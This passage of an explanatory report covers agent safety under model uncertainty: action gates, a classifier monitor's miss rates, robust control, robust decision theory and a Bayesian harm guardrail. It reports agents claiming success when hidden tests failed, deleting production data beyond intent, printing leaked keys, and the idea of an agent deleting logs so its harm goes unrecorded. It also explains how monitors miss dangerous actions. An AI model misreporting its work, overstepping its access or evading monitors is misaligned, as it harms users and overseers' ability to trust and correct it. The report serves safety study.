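Dhuri's tests also show how an agent can report success without stating the assumption it depends on. In 11 of 36 steps with the rules file, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported that its task was complete and all tests passed, but its code passed fewer than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. The agent's own tests did pass, but the task was complete only if the agent had understood it correctly. The agent had followed a general rule in the file that conflicted with the task, and then tested its code against that interpretation of the task.

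Agents can do better if a procedure makes them look for errors. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the agent predicts what an action will do, lists specific ways the prediction could be wrong, and tests each one without changing anything. The agent acts only if the tests rule out every suspected error. On hard tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the success rate was 14.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative when the model used its thinking mode, and 25.2 points higher when it did not. An obvious test for the PocketOS agent would have been to check whether production also used the volume.

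None of these experiments measures calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often its premises are true. Anthropic did find cases during training in which the model answered confidently after expressing uncertainty in its private reasoning. Dhuri's over-optimistic completion reports are another reason for caution. Without a record of how often an agent is right when it says it is "99% sure", that figure is a poor value for p.

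### What a gate can guarantee

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out what a gate can guarantee if it must decide on each action before an irreversible effect occurs. For a gate to block every violation of a policy and nothing else, each violation must become certain at a definite step, and the gate must be able to recognise that step from the history so far. For example, a gate can enforce a daily transfer limit by keeping a running total, but it can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it must allow or block the payment before anyone knows whether a confirmation will come.

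The guarantee also depends on the gate having correct information. The gate can easily enforce "Never delete a volume that production uses" if Railway's records correctly list what uses each volume. If the records are wrong, the gate can approve the same deletion.

Sometimes no record settles the matter, and a fallible judge has to estimate, for example, whether the user wanted a deletion. The gate will then make two kinds of error. If β is the highest acceptable rate of missed violations, Ray shows that the lowest achievable rate of wrongly blocked actions is

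B*(β) = roc(β)

The function roc depends on the information available to the judge. No combination of judges with the same information can do better, though more information may help.

Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a language model as a classifier to review actions in place of the user, illustrates the trade-off. In Anthropic's first published tests, a fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. With so few examples, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

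Results vary greatly with the test. Auto mode blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of an experiment in which it missed 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Ambiguous cases are hard for the classifier partly because it lacks information. As Anthropic first described it, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, so it could not have determined from a volume's ID alone whether production used the volume. Anthropic has since given it more information, such as whether a code repository has unsaved work that a command might discard.

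Ray also describes conformal calibration, a method for certifying a miss rate from examples. Suppose a judge gives danger scores to 52 dangerous actions, and the gate blocks any action that scores at least as high as the lowest of those scores. If the next dangerous action comes from the same distribution, the chance that it scores below all 52 and gets through is at most one in 53, or 1.9%. Certifying a lower rate from the same 52 examples would require the gate to block everything.

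This certificate is another conditional guarantee. It no longer applies if dangerous actions in real use differ from the examples, or if an attacker disguises them. Blocking also changes what the agent does next, because auto mode lets it try another approach after a block and intervenes after three blocks in a row. If each of three dangerous attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, so developers need to measure whole sessions as well as single commands.

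Wrongly blocking an action usually does less harm than wrongly allowing one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking actions in advance, accepts that its checks occasionally refuse valid actions because people can recover from those refusals.

### Permissions and judgement

Limited permissions can prevent a loss even when both the agent and its reviewer are wrong. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the volume, whatever it believed, if its token had only allowed it to change domains. This makes more work for people, who must choose permissions for each job and change them when a legitimate task needs more. Anthropic similarly says that sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of a system, are safe but that someone has to configure each new capability.

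Better judgement takes more time. Opus 4.6 checked more thoroughly than its predecessor, but sometimes spent too long exploring on simple tasks. An agent whose job includes deleting volumes still needs judgement, because the permissions it needs for that job also let it delete the wrong volume.

In March 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of Alexey Grigorev, who runs the education site DataTalks.Club, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Grigorev responded by changing the systems around the agent. According to Chandler, he added more backups in more places, daily tests that the backups could be restored, and protection against deletion. The daily tests are especially useful because they check an assumption that the backups' value depends on.

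Permissions need testing too. Crane thought his token was harmless. Dhuri, while studying how agents handle credentials, accidentally left four companies' API keys where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four. Someone who relies on a limited token can test it by trying to delete a disposable volume and checking that the service blocks the deletion.

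## Robust control and decision rules that distrust their own model

The designer of an autopilot cannot test an aircraft in every condition it will meet, so the design relies on equations for how the aircraft responds to its controls. These equations are always slightly wrong, and engineers want to know how wrong they can be before the autopilot fails. By the 1970s they had a method for designing optimal controllers, called LQG, and many hoped that it guaranteed some tolerance for such errors. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, gave a counterexample showing that it does not.

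### What the regulator optimises

A regulator is a controller that holds a system near a target. The letters LQG stand for linear equations of motion, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Tu (2017) writes the model as

ẋ = Ax + Bu + v
y = Cx + w

The state of the system is x (for a drone, its position and speed), ẋ is its rate of change, u is the command and y is the measurement. A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers, and v and w are random disturbances to the motion and the measurement, respectively. The regulator minimises the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The first term penalises distance from the target and the second penalises control effort. The designer chooses the weights Q and R.

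The optimal design has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the system's state by running the model alongside the real system and correcting the estimate with each measurement. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) then multiplies the estimate by fixed gains to produce the command. Designers can work out the two parts separately, and the combination is still optimal if the model is right.

### Margins when sensors measure every state

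A control loop is stable if disturbances die away. Its stability margins are the model errors it can tolerate before becoming unstable. The gain margin is for errors in how strongly the system responds, as when an aircraft's nose rises twice as fast as the model predicts. The phase margin is for extra lag, and a margin of 60° allows a lag of up to a sixth of a cycle. MIT's lecture notes *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) treat both margins as limits on the model's relative error.

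If sensors measure every state exactly, the LQR has generous margins. It stays stable if the real response is anywhere above half the modelled strength, with no upper limit, or lags by anything up to 60°. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, derive this from the equation that makes the regulator optimal. Suppose a sine wave enters the loop at the command, and let L be the factor that describes its change in size and timing after one trip round. Feedback subtracts the returning wave, so if L = −1 the wave sustains itself and the loop is on the edge of instability. For a system with one command, optimality implies that at every frequency

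|1 + L|² = 1 + (a term that is never negative)

L therefore stays at least 1 away from the dangerous point −1. If the real system responds m times as strongly as the model, the loop reaches the edge of instability only when mL = −1, or L = −1/m. For any m above ½, that point is less than 1 away from −1, so L cannot be there. An extra lag of φ would be dangerous only if L were 2 sin(φ/2) away from −1. For any lag below 60°, this distance is less than 1, so L cannot be that close.

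The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, including that every state is measured. That condition is often not met. For example, MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) reports that sensors measure only two of the three states in the course's magnetic levitation experiment.

### Doyle's two-state example

The Kalman filter fills in the missing states, and it has good margins of its own. Bernhardsson and Åström recall that engineers long hoped to find margins for the combination, since both of its parts were robust. Doyle's example has two states and a sensor for only one of them:

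ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + v
ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + v
y = x₁ + w

The designer believes that m, the strength of the response to a command, is exactly 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Solving the design equations gives a regulator gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) and a filter gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ²), where σ² is the strength of the noise v and the measurement noise has strength 1. Tu works through the algebra and finds that the loop can be stable only if

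1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

The first condition requires m to be below 1 + 1/(df), and the second requires it to be above 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). As d and f grow, both limits approach 1. With d = f = 10,000, the upper limit is 1.00000001, so the loop becomes unstable if the real response is one part in a million stronger than the model. Gentler weights don't help much, because d and f are always greater than 4, so the loop is unstable whenever the response is more than 6.25% too strong. If both states were measured, the same regulator would be stable for every m above 2/f, which is 0.0002 when f = 10,000.

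The filter causes the trouble because it predicts the effect of each command with the same wrong value of m. The regulator then acts on the filter's bad estimates, which makes the next estimates worse. An agent that uses one world model both to interpret its observations and to choose its actions can fail in the same way.

Doyle observed that stability margins shrink when the designer puts a small penalty on control effort or assumes strong noise, although engineers had often thought these choices made a design less sensitive. He concluded that designers must test the margins of each design. Bernhardsson and Åström did so for a textbook controller meant to reduce the effect of wind gusts on an aircraft. It damped a vibration well in the model, but a 5% change in the aircraft's response would have made the control loop unstable.

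Doyle also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. In his example, if the designer pretends that strong noise enters only through the command, the margins approach those of the full-state regulator. But the filter then estimates less accurately when the model is right.

### Stability for a whole set of models

Robust control makes the tolerance part of the design. The engineer chooses an uncertainty set, a collection of models around the nominal one, and looks for a controller that is stable for every member. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe one such set as

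P = P₀(1 + WΔ)

P₀ is the nominal model and P is a possible real system. W gives the largest relative error at each frequency, and it usually grows with frequency because models tend to leave out fast effects. Δ is any stable system whose gain is at most 1 at every frequency.

To test the design, the engineer separates Δ from the rest of the loop. Let M be the response of everything else, from the output of Δ back to its input. The norm ‖M‖∞ is the largest amplification M produces at any frequency. The small-gain theorem states that, if M is stable, the loop is stable for every permitted Δ exactly when

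‖M‖∞ < 1

The loop is stable when ‖M‖∞ is below 1 because a signal that passes through Δ and then M comes back smaller, so it decays. If ‖M‖∞ is 1 or more, some permitted Δ makes the loop unstable.

If the relative error may be as large as 20% at every frequency, the loop without W must amplify the error signal by a factor of less than 5. In Doyle's example, the amplification of a constant signal is df, or 100 million when both gains are 10,000, so the theorem permits a relative error of less than one part in 100 million. An engineer who had calculated this number would have rejected the design without guessing which error would occur.

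A robust guarantee still depends on the real system being in the set. That premise is more likely to be true than "the model is right", and easier to report. But the set above assumes that the nominal model includes every unstable motion of the real system. If engineers have missed one, making W larger does not bring the real system into the set.

The opposite mistake is to make the uncertainty set so large that it includes systems that could never exist. The small-gain test ignores what engineers know about the timing of an error and treats errors in two components as if they could combine in any way. Dahleh and colleagues note that such a set greatly overstates the uncertainty when only a few numbers in a known equation are in doubt. The controller then performs worse because it is designed to handle impossible systems too, and sometimes no controller passes the test.

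In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) called the notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly" and judged that the LQR guarantees had been of no practical value. His objection applies to universal guarantees that don't account for a particular machine's likely errors. An engineer who measures those errors and designs for them has a better reason for confidence.

### A price on departing from the model

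Robust control tells an engineer which designs are stable, but many agents have to compare gambles. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, bring ideas from robust control into decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Their earlier multiplier rule starts with one trusted probability model, q, and values each action by

V = min over p of { E_p[U] + θ R(p‖q) }

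U is the utility of the outcome, and E_p is its average under an alternative model p. R is relative entropy, a measure of how far p is from q:

R(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)), summed over outcomes s

One can picture an opponent who picks p to make the action look bad but incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of distance between p and the agent's model, q. A large θ keeps p close to q, so the agent nearly trusts its model, while a small θ means strong distrust. The agent chooses the action with the highest V.

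The minimisation has an exact solution, which QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* uses in a version for decisions over time:

V = −θ log E_q[exp(−U/θ)]

The worst-case model multiplies the original probability of each outcome by exp(−U/θ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. This makes bad outcomes more probable and increases the probability of the worst ones by the largest factor.

Take a gamble that gains 1 with probability 0.999 and loses 100 with probability 0.001, where the alternative is a safe 0. Its plain expected value is 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.90. At θ = 100, the rule gives

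V = −100 log(0.999 e^(−0.01) + 0.001 e^1) ≈ 0.83

The worst-case probability of losing is 0.27%, and the agent still accepts. At θ = 20, that probability is 13.5% and V is about −1.9, so the agent declines. The agent accepts when θ is above about 28 and declines when it is below.

These values of θ suit only these stakes, because θ has the same units as utility. If the gain were 10 and the loss 1,000, θ would also have to be ten times as large to produce the same decision. A developer therefore can't use one value of θ for both a typing error and a database.

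The rule also cannot add outcomes that the model leaves out. Relative entropy is infinite if p gives some probability to an outcome that has none under q, so no finite θ makes the agent consider that outcome. The delivery agent that wrongly believed half its trips would be punctual could use the rule to guard against a long run of late ones, because the relative entropy of "every trip is late" is finite, at log 2, or about 0.69, per trip. But if the agent's list of outcomes contained only "punctual" and "late", the rule could not protect it from driving off a collapsed bridge.

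An observer may not be able to tell an agent's distrust of its model from a dislike of risk. QuantEcon shows that two agents can make identical choices even if one trusts its model and is very risk-averse, while the other doubts its model and is much less risk-averse. To explain share prices with agents who trust their model, Thomas Tallarini needed a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 or 75, far above anything seen in insurance or wages. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent later showed that modest doubts about the model could explain the same prices. An agent that declines a task should therefore report whether its reason is doubt about its model or dislike of risk, because more evidence about the world can remove only the doubt.

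### How much distrust the evidence allows

To choose θ, Hansen, Sargent and others ask how easily data could separate the trusted model from the worst case. Suppose a statistician has N records and picks whichever model makes them more likely. Let p_A be the probability of wrongly picking the worst case when the trusted model is true, and p_B the probability of the opposite mistake. The detection-error probability is their average:

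p = ½(p_A + p_B)

The detection error probability is the chance of mistaking the agent's model for the worst-case model, or the reverse, given the available records. It is 50% if the models are indistinguishable and near zero if the records would almost always separate them. The agent sets a minimum, such as 10%, and uses the lowest θ (the penalty on departures from its own model) whose worst case still meets it. It then guards only against models that the data could not readily rule out.

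For the gamble, with independent records of earlier plays, the figures are:

| θ | Worst-case chance of losing | Value V | Detection error, 10 records | Detection error, 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27% | 0.83 | 49% | 43% |
| 28 | 3.6% | 0.01 | 35% | 6% |
| 20 | 13.5% | −1.9 | 12% | 0.01% |

With ten records and a 10% threshold, the agent is allowed to use θ = 20, so it declines. With a hundred records it must use a θ above 28, so it accepts. A lower threshold would make it more cautious, and the method doesn't determine which threshold is right. But it turns an obscure parameter into a question people can discuss, which is how unlikely a mistake must be before the agent stops guarding against it.

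Evidence about rare losses accumulates slowly. After 1,000 records, the detection error at θ = 100 is still about 25%, even though a loss is nearly three times as likely in the worst case as in the trusted model. The records must also come from the situation the agent is in now. A thousand deletions of test volumes would provide little evidence about the risk of deleting a volume that production uses.

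The calculation depends only on the number of records, not their contents. Suppose two of the first ten plays are losses. Under the trusted model, the chance of this is less than one in 20,000, so the agent should trust the model less than it did before it had any records. A sensible rule would lower θ when the data fit badly and raise it as good evidence accumulates. An agent that keeps θ fixed can still use a separate statistical alarm to detect when the model has stopped fitting.

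### Several models, all possibly wrong

The multiplier rule starts from one model, but an agent often has several. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues keep ambiguity about which model is right apart from the fear that none of them is. They call the models with a scientific or practical rationale "structured" and collect them in a set Q. All other probability distributions are "unstructured", and serve only to test how badly a decision might turn out if the structured models are wrong. The criterion is

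V = min over p of { E_p[U] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }

where c measures the distance from p to q. A structured model costs nothing, and an unstructured one costs more the further it lies from the nearest structured one. If c is θ times relative entropy, the calculation is simple: apply the multiplier rule to each structured model and take the lowest result.

Suppose the agent has two models of the gamble, one with a 0.1% chance of losing and one with a 0.5% chance. A Bayesian who thinks them equally likely values the gamble at about 0.70. An agent that is sure one of the models is right, but worries about which, uses the 0.5% model and values the gamble at 0.50. If it also fears that both models are wrong, the value falls to 0.13 at θ = 100 and to about −0.61 at θ = 50, where the agent declines the gamble.

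Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from conditions on two rankings of actions. The cautious ranking places f above g only if f has at least as high a robust value under every structured model, which leaves many pairs unranked. At θ = 50, for example, the gamble is worth 0.67 under the first model and −0.61 under the second, so the cautious ranking places neither the gamble nor the safe 0 above the other. The second ranking describes the agent's choices and must cover every pair. It agrees with the cautious ranking on every pair that the cautious ranking covers. If the cautious ranking does not place an uncertain action above a sure outcome, the agent must choose the sure outcome, so here it must take the safe 0.

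Both rankings must also meet some basic conditions, including that they are transitive and that an action ranks at least as high as another if it turns out at least as well in every state of the world. The axioms show which patterns of choice amount to using this criterion, but not that an agent ought to choose this way. They also don't determine θ or the contents of Q.

Hansen and Sargent describe the two worries in statistical terms. A statistical model has a likelihood, which gives the probability of each outcome if certain parameters are right, and a prior over those parameters. A decision maker may trust the likelihoods but doubt the prior, or the reverse. Hansen and Sargent show that the axioms other economists based on their robust-control work represent doubt about the prior, although the original concern was misspecified likelihoods. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification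 in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) models a decision maker who has both worries and applies them repeatedly over time, measuring distance by relative entropy.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and planning for agents whose hypotheses may leave out the truth. Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor introduced it in 2020. A hypothesis in this theory can be incomplete. For example, it might state that a road is open between 30% and 70% of the time without assigning probabilities within that range. Uncertainty of this kind, with no probabilities attached, is called Knightian. The agent judges each policy by its worst expected result across everything the hypothesis allows, and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

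Learning is the difficult part. If an agent picks a plan for its worst case and then forgets the possibilities that an observation has ruled out, a different case may become the worst, and it may abandon the plan. The theory prevents this by carrying forward the value of what did not happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each possibility by a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and value a reward function f as

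λ E_μ[f] + b

Suppose the agent starts with scale λ = 1 and offset b = 0. It then observes an event that had a 60% chance under μ, and in the other 40% of cases its plan would have earned 0.5 on average. The scale becomes 0.6 and the offset becomes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The agent then rescales the whole set. If the set contains only one possibility, this procedure is the same as Bayes' law.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for small problems without changing states. In one test, arm 1 of a slot machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change unpredictably at every step. The agent always pulled arm 2, which guaranteed an average payout rate of at least 0.4. In another test, Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent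 chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy.

The most informative experiment had two arms, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that did so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, but not "safe" ones, the 70% arm also occasionally gave a penalty of 1,000. The reported figures imply 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of the penalty on each pull of that arm in a risky world. The Bayesian agents started with a definite probability of being in a risky world, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the actual world.

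| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the Bayesian agent with the bad prior suffered. The tradeoff was that it avoided the better arm on about 99 of 100 pulls when nearly all worlds were safe.

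Whether the infra-Bayesian agent's caution is worthwhile depends on how bad the catastrophe is. Always pulling the better arm would lose nothing in a safe world and 960 in a risky one. If 1% of worlds are risky, the average loss is 9.6, well below the infra-Bayesian agent's loss of about 39. The cautious policy would lose less on average only if the loss from a catastrophe were more than about 4,000 instead of 1,000.

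The experiment is a weaker test of misspecification than it may appear. The badly calibrated Bayesian's hypotheses included the true one, because it still gave risky worlds a 1% chance, and one catastrophe was enough to show that it was in such a world. The infra-Bayesian agent also started with a model of what a trap would look like. If neither agent had considered traps, planning for the worst case over the wrong set of hypotheses would not have protected the infra-Bayesian agent either.

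### Putting the doubt in the prior

A Bayesian can object that this machinery is unnecessary, because an agent that suspects its model should give some probability to other models and then maximise expected utility as usual. Suppose the agent gives a 10% chance to a model in which the gamble's loss has a probability of 10%. The overall probability of losing becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.09%, the expected value falls to about −0.10, and the agent declines the gamble. A Bayesian guardrail develops this approach by bounding the probability of harm across plausible hypotheses.

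The 2026 experiments partly support the objection. With the right prior, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian one in risky worlds. In the test with two intervals, Aryal and colleagues gave the Bayesian agents priors that put all their weight on one corner of the permitted range. They acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led to arm 2. But they argue that the stated limits don't determine a prior, so the agent's behaviour depends on an extra choice that nobody has justified.

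The same holds for the 10% in the gamble, which is hard to justify, like the chance of harm from a flawed argument in Ord's formula. A robust rule avoids stating that number but requires a similar choice, of θ or the boundary of the set. People need different information to make that choice. An engineer may be able to measure that an actuator is accurate to within 5% without knowing how errors are distributed inside that range. A set then accurately describes what the engineer knows. If there are good records of how often each error occurs, a prior makes better use of them than a set does.

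The two approaches can also lead to different actions. The worst-case model depends on the bet, so no single prior explains all the choices of an agent using the multiplier rule. At θ = 20, the agent declines the gamble, which it values at −1.9. It would also decline the other side, which loses 1 with probability 0.999 and gains 100 with probability 0.001, because it values that at about −0.98. A Bayesian with the same utilities would accept one side unless the expected value was exactly zero. Someone who thinks rationality requires consistent probabilities will count this against the robust rule. Its defenders can answer that an agent with no good model has no reason to take either side.

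### Whether worst cases forbid everything

Another objection is that worst-case reasoning leads to paralysis. If the set includes every disaster anyone can describe, every choice looks terrible, including doing nothing. This problem didn't arise in the gamble because one option was certain to yield 0, but every action available to the controller of an aircraft in flight carries some risk.

The objection is strong against a hard set with a generous boundary, because such a set gives a model just inside the boundary as much weight as the most plausible one and ignores a model just outside. The multiplier rule is more gradual, since a distant model affects the decision only if the harm expected under it outweighs the penalty, and the detection-error method uses evidence to set that penalty. An infra-Bayesian agent can combine the two kinds of doubt by averaging where it has probabilities and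 planning for the worst case only where it has none. Aryal and colleagues did this in the trap experiment, where the agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm gave the higher reward.

The infra-Bayesian agent is still somewhat cautious in the test with two intervals, where it would keep pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 had given a higher reward every time. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then change it. That is right if there is an adversary, but if the rewards vary only by chance, the caution wastes most of what the agent could have learned. The designer therefore needs a reason to believe that an adversary is there. Doyle admitted something similar about robust control. He wrote that planning for noise that strikes at the most harmful frequency "would seem misguided", except that it let engineers treat noise and model error with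 one method. Later work restored a more realistic treatment of noise while keeping the worst case for errors in the model.

Distrust also makes checking more valuable. Suppose the agent can give up 0.05 to learn in advance whether the gamble will lose, and decline if it will. An agent that trusts its model gains about 0.05 from the check, because the gamble's value rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The agent with θ = 20 gains about 0.95, because it would otherwise have declined and received 0. If the check is reliable, even a distrustful agent can take the gamble without risking the loss.

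## A Bayesian guardrail that bounds the probability of harm

An agent that averages over several theories can still take a dangerous action, because the average risk may be low even when the true theory predicts disaster. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks it if the estimated chance of harm is above a set limit. The guardrail bases this estimate on the most alarming plausible theory instead of the average.

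They illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of ten members put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 60%. A guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action if it used the average, which is about 6%, but block it if it used the highest estimate. The highest estimate can never be lower than the correct member's, so using it is safe as long as the correct theory is on the committee. The drawback is that one badly mistaken member can block everything, so the guardrail needs a way to drop implausible theories without dropping the true one.

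### How the bound works

A theory here gives the probability of each new observation and the probability that a given action causes harm. The agent starts with a list of theories and a prior over them, and updates by Bayes' law.

In the simplest case, observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the true theory has a positive prior, its posterior approaches 1, so after enough observations it is the most probable theory. From then on, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. That theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. If it predicted less, its product would be smaller than the true theory's, because its posterior is no higher. But this result doesn't specify how many observations are enough. An acting agent also influences what it observes, so its observations are rarely independent draws.

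The main result does not need independence. Let p be the current posterior of the true theory and W = 1/p. If the next observation is z, Bayes' law gives

W_new = Σⱼ P(j) Pⱼ(z) / (p · P*(z))

P(j) is the current posterior of theory j, Pⱼ(z) is the probability that theory j gives to z, and P*(z) is the true probability. To find the expected value of W_new, multiply by P*(z) and sum over every z. P*(z) cancels, and each theory's probabilities add up to 1, so

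E[W_new] ≤ (1/p) · Σⱼ P(j) · Σ_z Pⱼ(z) = 1/p = W

Mathematicians call a quantity like W, which never rises on average, a supermartingale. For example, the delivery agent from the start of the report gave a 10% prior to its road being poor, so if the road is poor, W starts at 10. A late trip raises the posterior to 36% and lowers W to 2.8. A punctual trip lowers the posterior to 5.8% and raises W to 17.2. On a poor road the two are equally likely, so the average is still 10.

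A gambler in a fair game has at most a one in ten chance of ever multiplying her money by ten. Ville's inequality extends this to any supermartingale that is never negative. W therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, which means that the truth has at least a 90% chance of always keeping a tenth of its prior. In general, for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

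posterior of the truth ≥ δ × prior of the truth, at all times

The guardrail uses this to choose a candidate set. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The combined posterior is at most 1, so every theory with a posterior of α or more stays in the set. If α is less than δ times the prior of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the truth never leaves the set, and

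true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm predicted by any candidate

The bound holds for every action at every time, so engineers do not have to divide δ among the agent's decisions. It also holds even if the true theory never becomes the most probable one. When the guardrail blocks an action, it can report which theory predicted the harm, so a person knows what to check.

### The price of keeping the truth in the set

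With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. A theory then stays in the set at least until its posterior falls below about a tenth of its starting value. At the start, all 1,024 theories are in the set, and any one of them can block an action.

Longer lists of theories make the guardrail more cautious. With a million equally likely theories, α must be below one in ten million. If the prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe a theory, a true theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and α must be below a tenth of that. The developer has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. If the list is finite, the developer can use the smallest prior to set a safe value, but an infinite list has no smallest positive prior, so no value of α is sure to be low enough.

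In Ord's formula, δ would be only part of the chance that the argument fails, because it covers just misleading data. The argument could also fail because the list leaves out the truth or because a programmer made a mistake.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent can see ten features of each arm, each either on or off. A hidden list determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of listed features that are on. Each reward also includes random noise with a variance of 1. The agent starts by giving equal probability to all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists.

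The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, set to the average reward expected from the best arm. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards, so its preferences conflict with safety, much as the pursuit of profit can. An episode lasts up to 25 steps but ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail blocks every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each of four guardrails, with various limits C on the estimated chance of an explosion.

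| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true theory's | Almost no deaths when C is low, many when C = 0.1 |
| Posterior average | The average over all theories | No deaths when C is low, frequent deaths and usually less reward than cheating when C is higher |
| Candidate set | The highest in the set | Few deaths and little reward when α is near 0, frequent deaths when α is near 1 |
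| Single cautious theory | That of the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm | About as cautious as the candidate set with a low α |

Even perfect knowledge did not prevent deaths at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each step separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. Engineers who want a safe episode must therefore set the limit for each action much lower than the risk they would accept for the whole episode.

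A low α leaves so little reward because of how the game is designed. The candidate set initially includes the theory that every feature counts. If an arm has five features on, two or three of them would typically count. The explosion threshold is about 4.1, so the true chance of an explosion is about 5% if the arm's average reward is 2.5. Under the most pessimistic theory, in which all five features count, the average is 5 and the chance is about 80%. The guardrail therefore blocks the arm, and the agent never gets the observation that would have shown the arm to be safer.

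With intermediate values of α, the candidate set did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. For α above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee in this game. The set's highest estimate still usually exceeded the true risk, but mostly for arms that were not very dangerous. When an arm's true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. An engineer should therefore measure a guardrail's accuracy on dangerous actions separately.

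The experiment also satisfied the theorem's hardest premise by design. The true list was always among the 1,024, and the agent could calculate its posterior exactly.

### When harm and its record come apart

An agent learns about harm from records, such as sensor readings or accident reports. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts actual harm with one that predicts recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so more data doesn't change their relative probability.

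Suppose the two theories are equally likely, and the agent then causes harm that nobody records. If a record showing no harm had a 1% chance under the theory of actual harm and almost 100% under the theory of recorded harm, the probability of the theory of actual harm, which is correct, falls from 50% to about 1%. The agent has wrongly learned that an action is harmless if it leaves no record. A coding agent could produce such data by deleting an error log.

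If α is low enough, both theories will probably be in the candidate set until the first recording failure. So if tampering with the records counts as harm under the theory of actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. It can't stop a sensor from breaking by itself. After a recording failure, the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that the true theory generates the data.

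### When the truth is not on the list

If the truth has a prior of zero, α would have to be below zero, so no candidate set has a guarantee. If the observations are independent, the agent's posterior still concentrates on the theories with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. This is why the delivery agent with the collapsed bridge settled on "poor", whose relative entropy from the truth is 0.69 per trip, compared with 2.30 for "good".

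The theory that fits the data best overall may be the least accurate about harm, because relative entropy gives little weight to rare events. Suppose that on a certain route 30% of trips are late and one in 1,000 ends in an accident. One theory has the right rate of late trips but puts accidents at one in a million. Another has the right accident rate but expects 40% of trips to be late. The relative entropy from the truth is about 0.006 per trip for the first theory and 0.022 for the second, so the agent comes to believe the first, which underestimates accidents a thousandfold. If the two theories start out equally likely, the guardrail with α = 0.0001 will typically drop the one with the right accident rate after about 600 trips.

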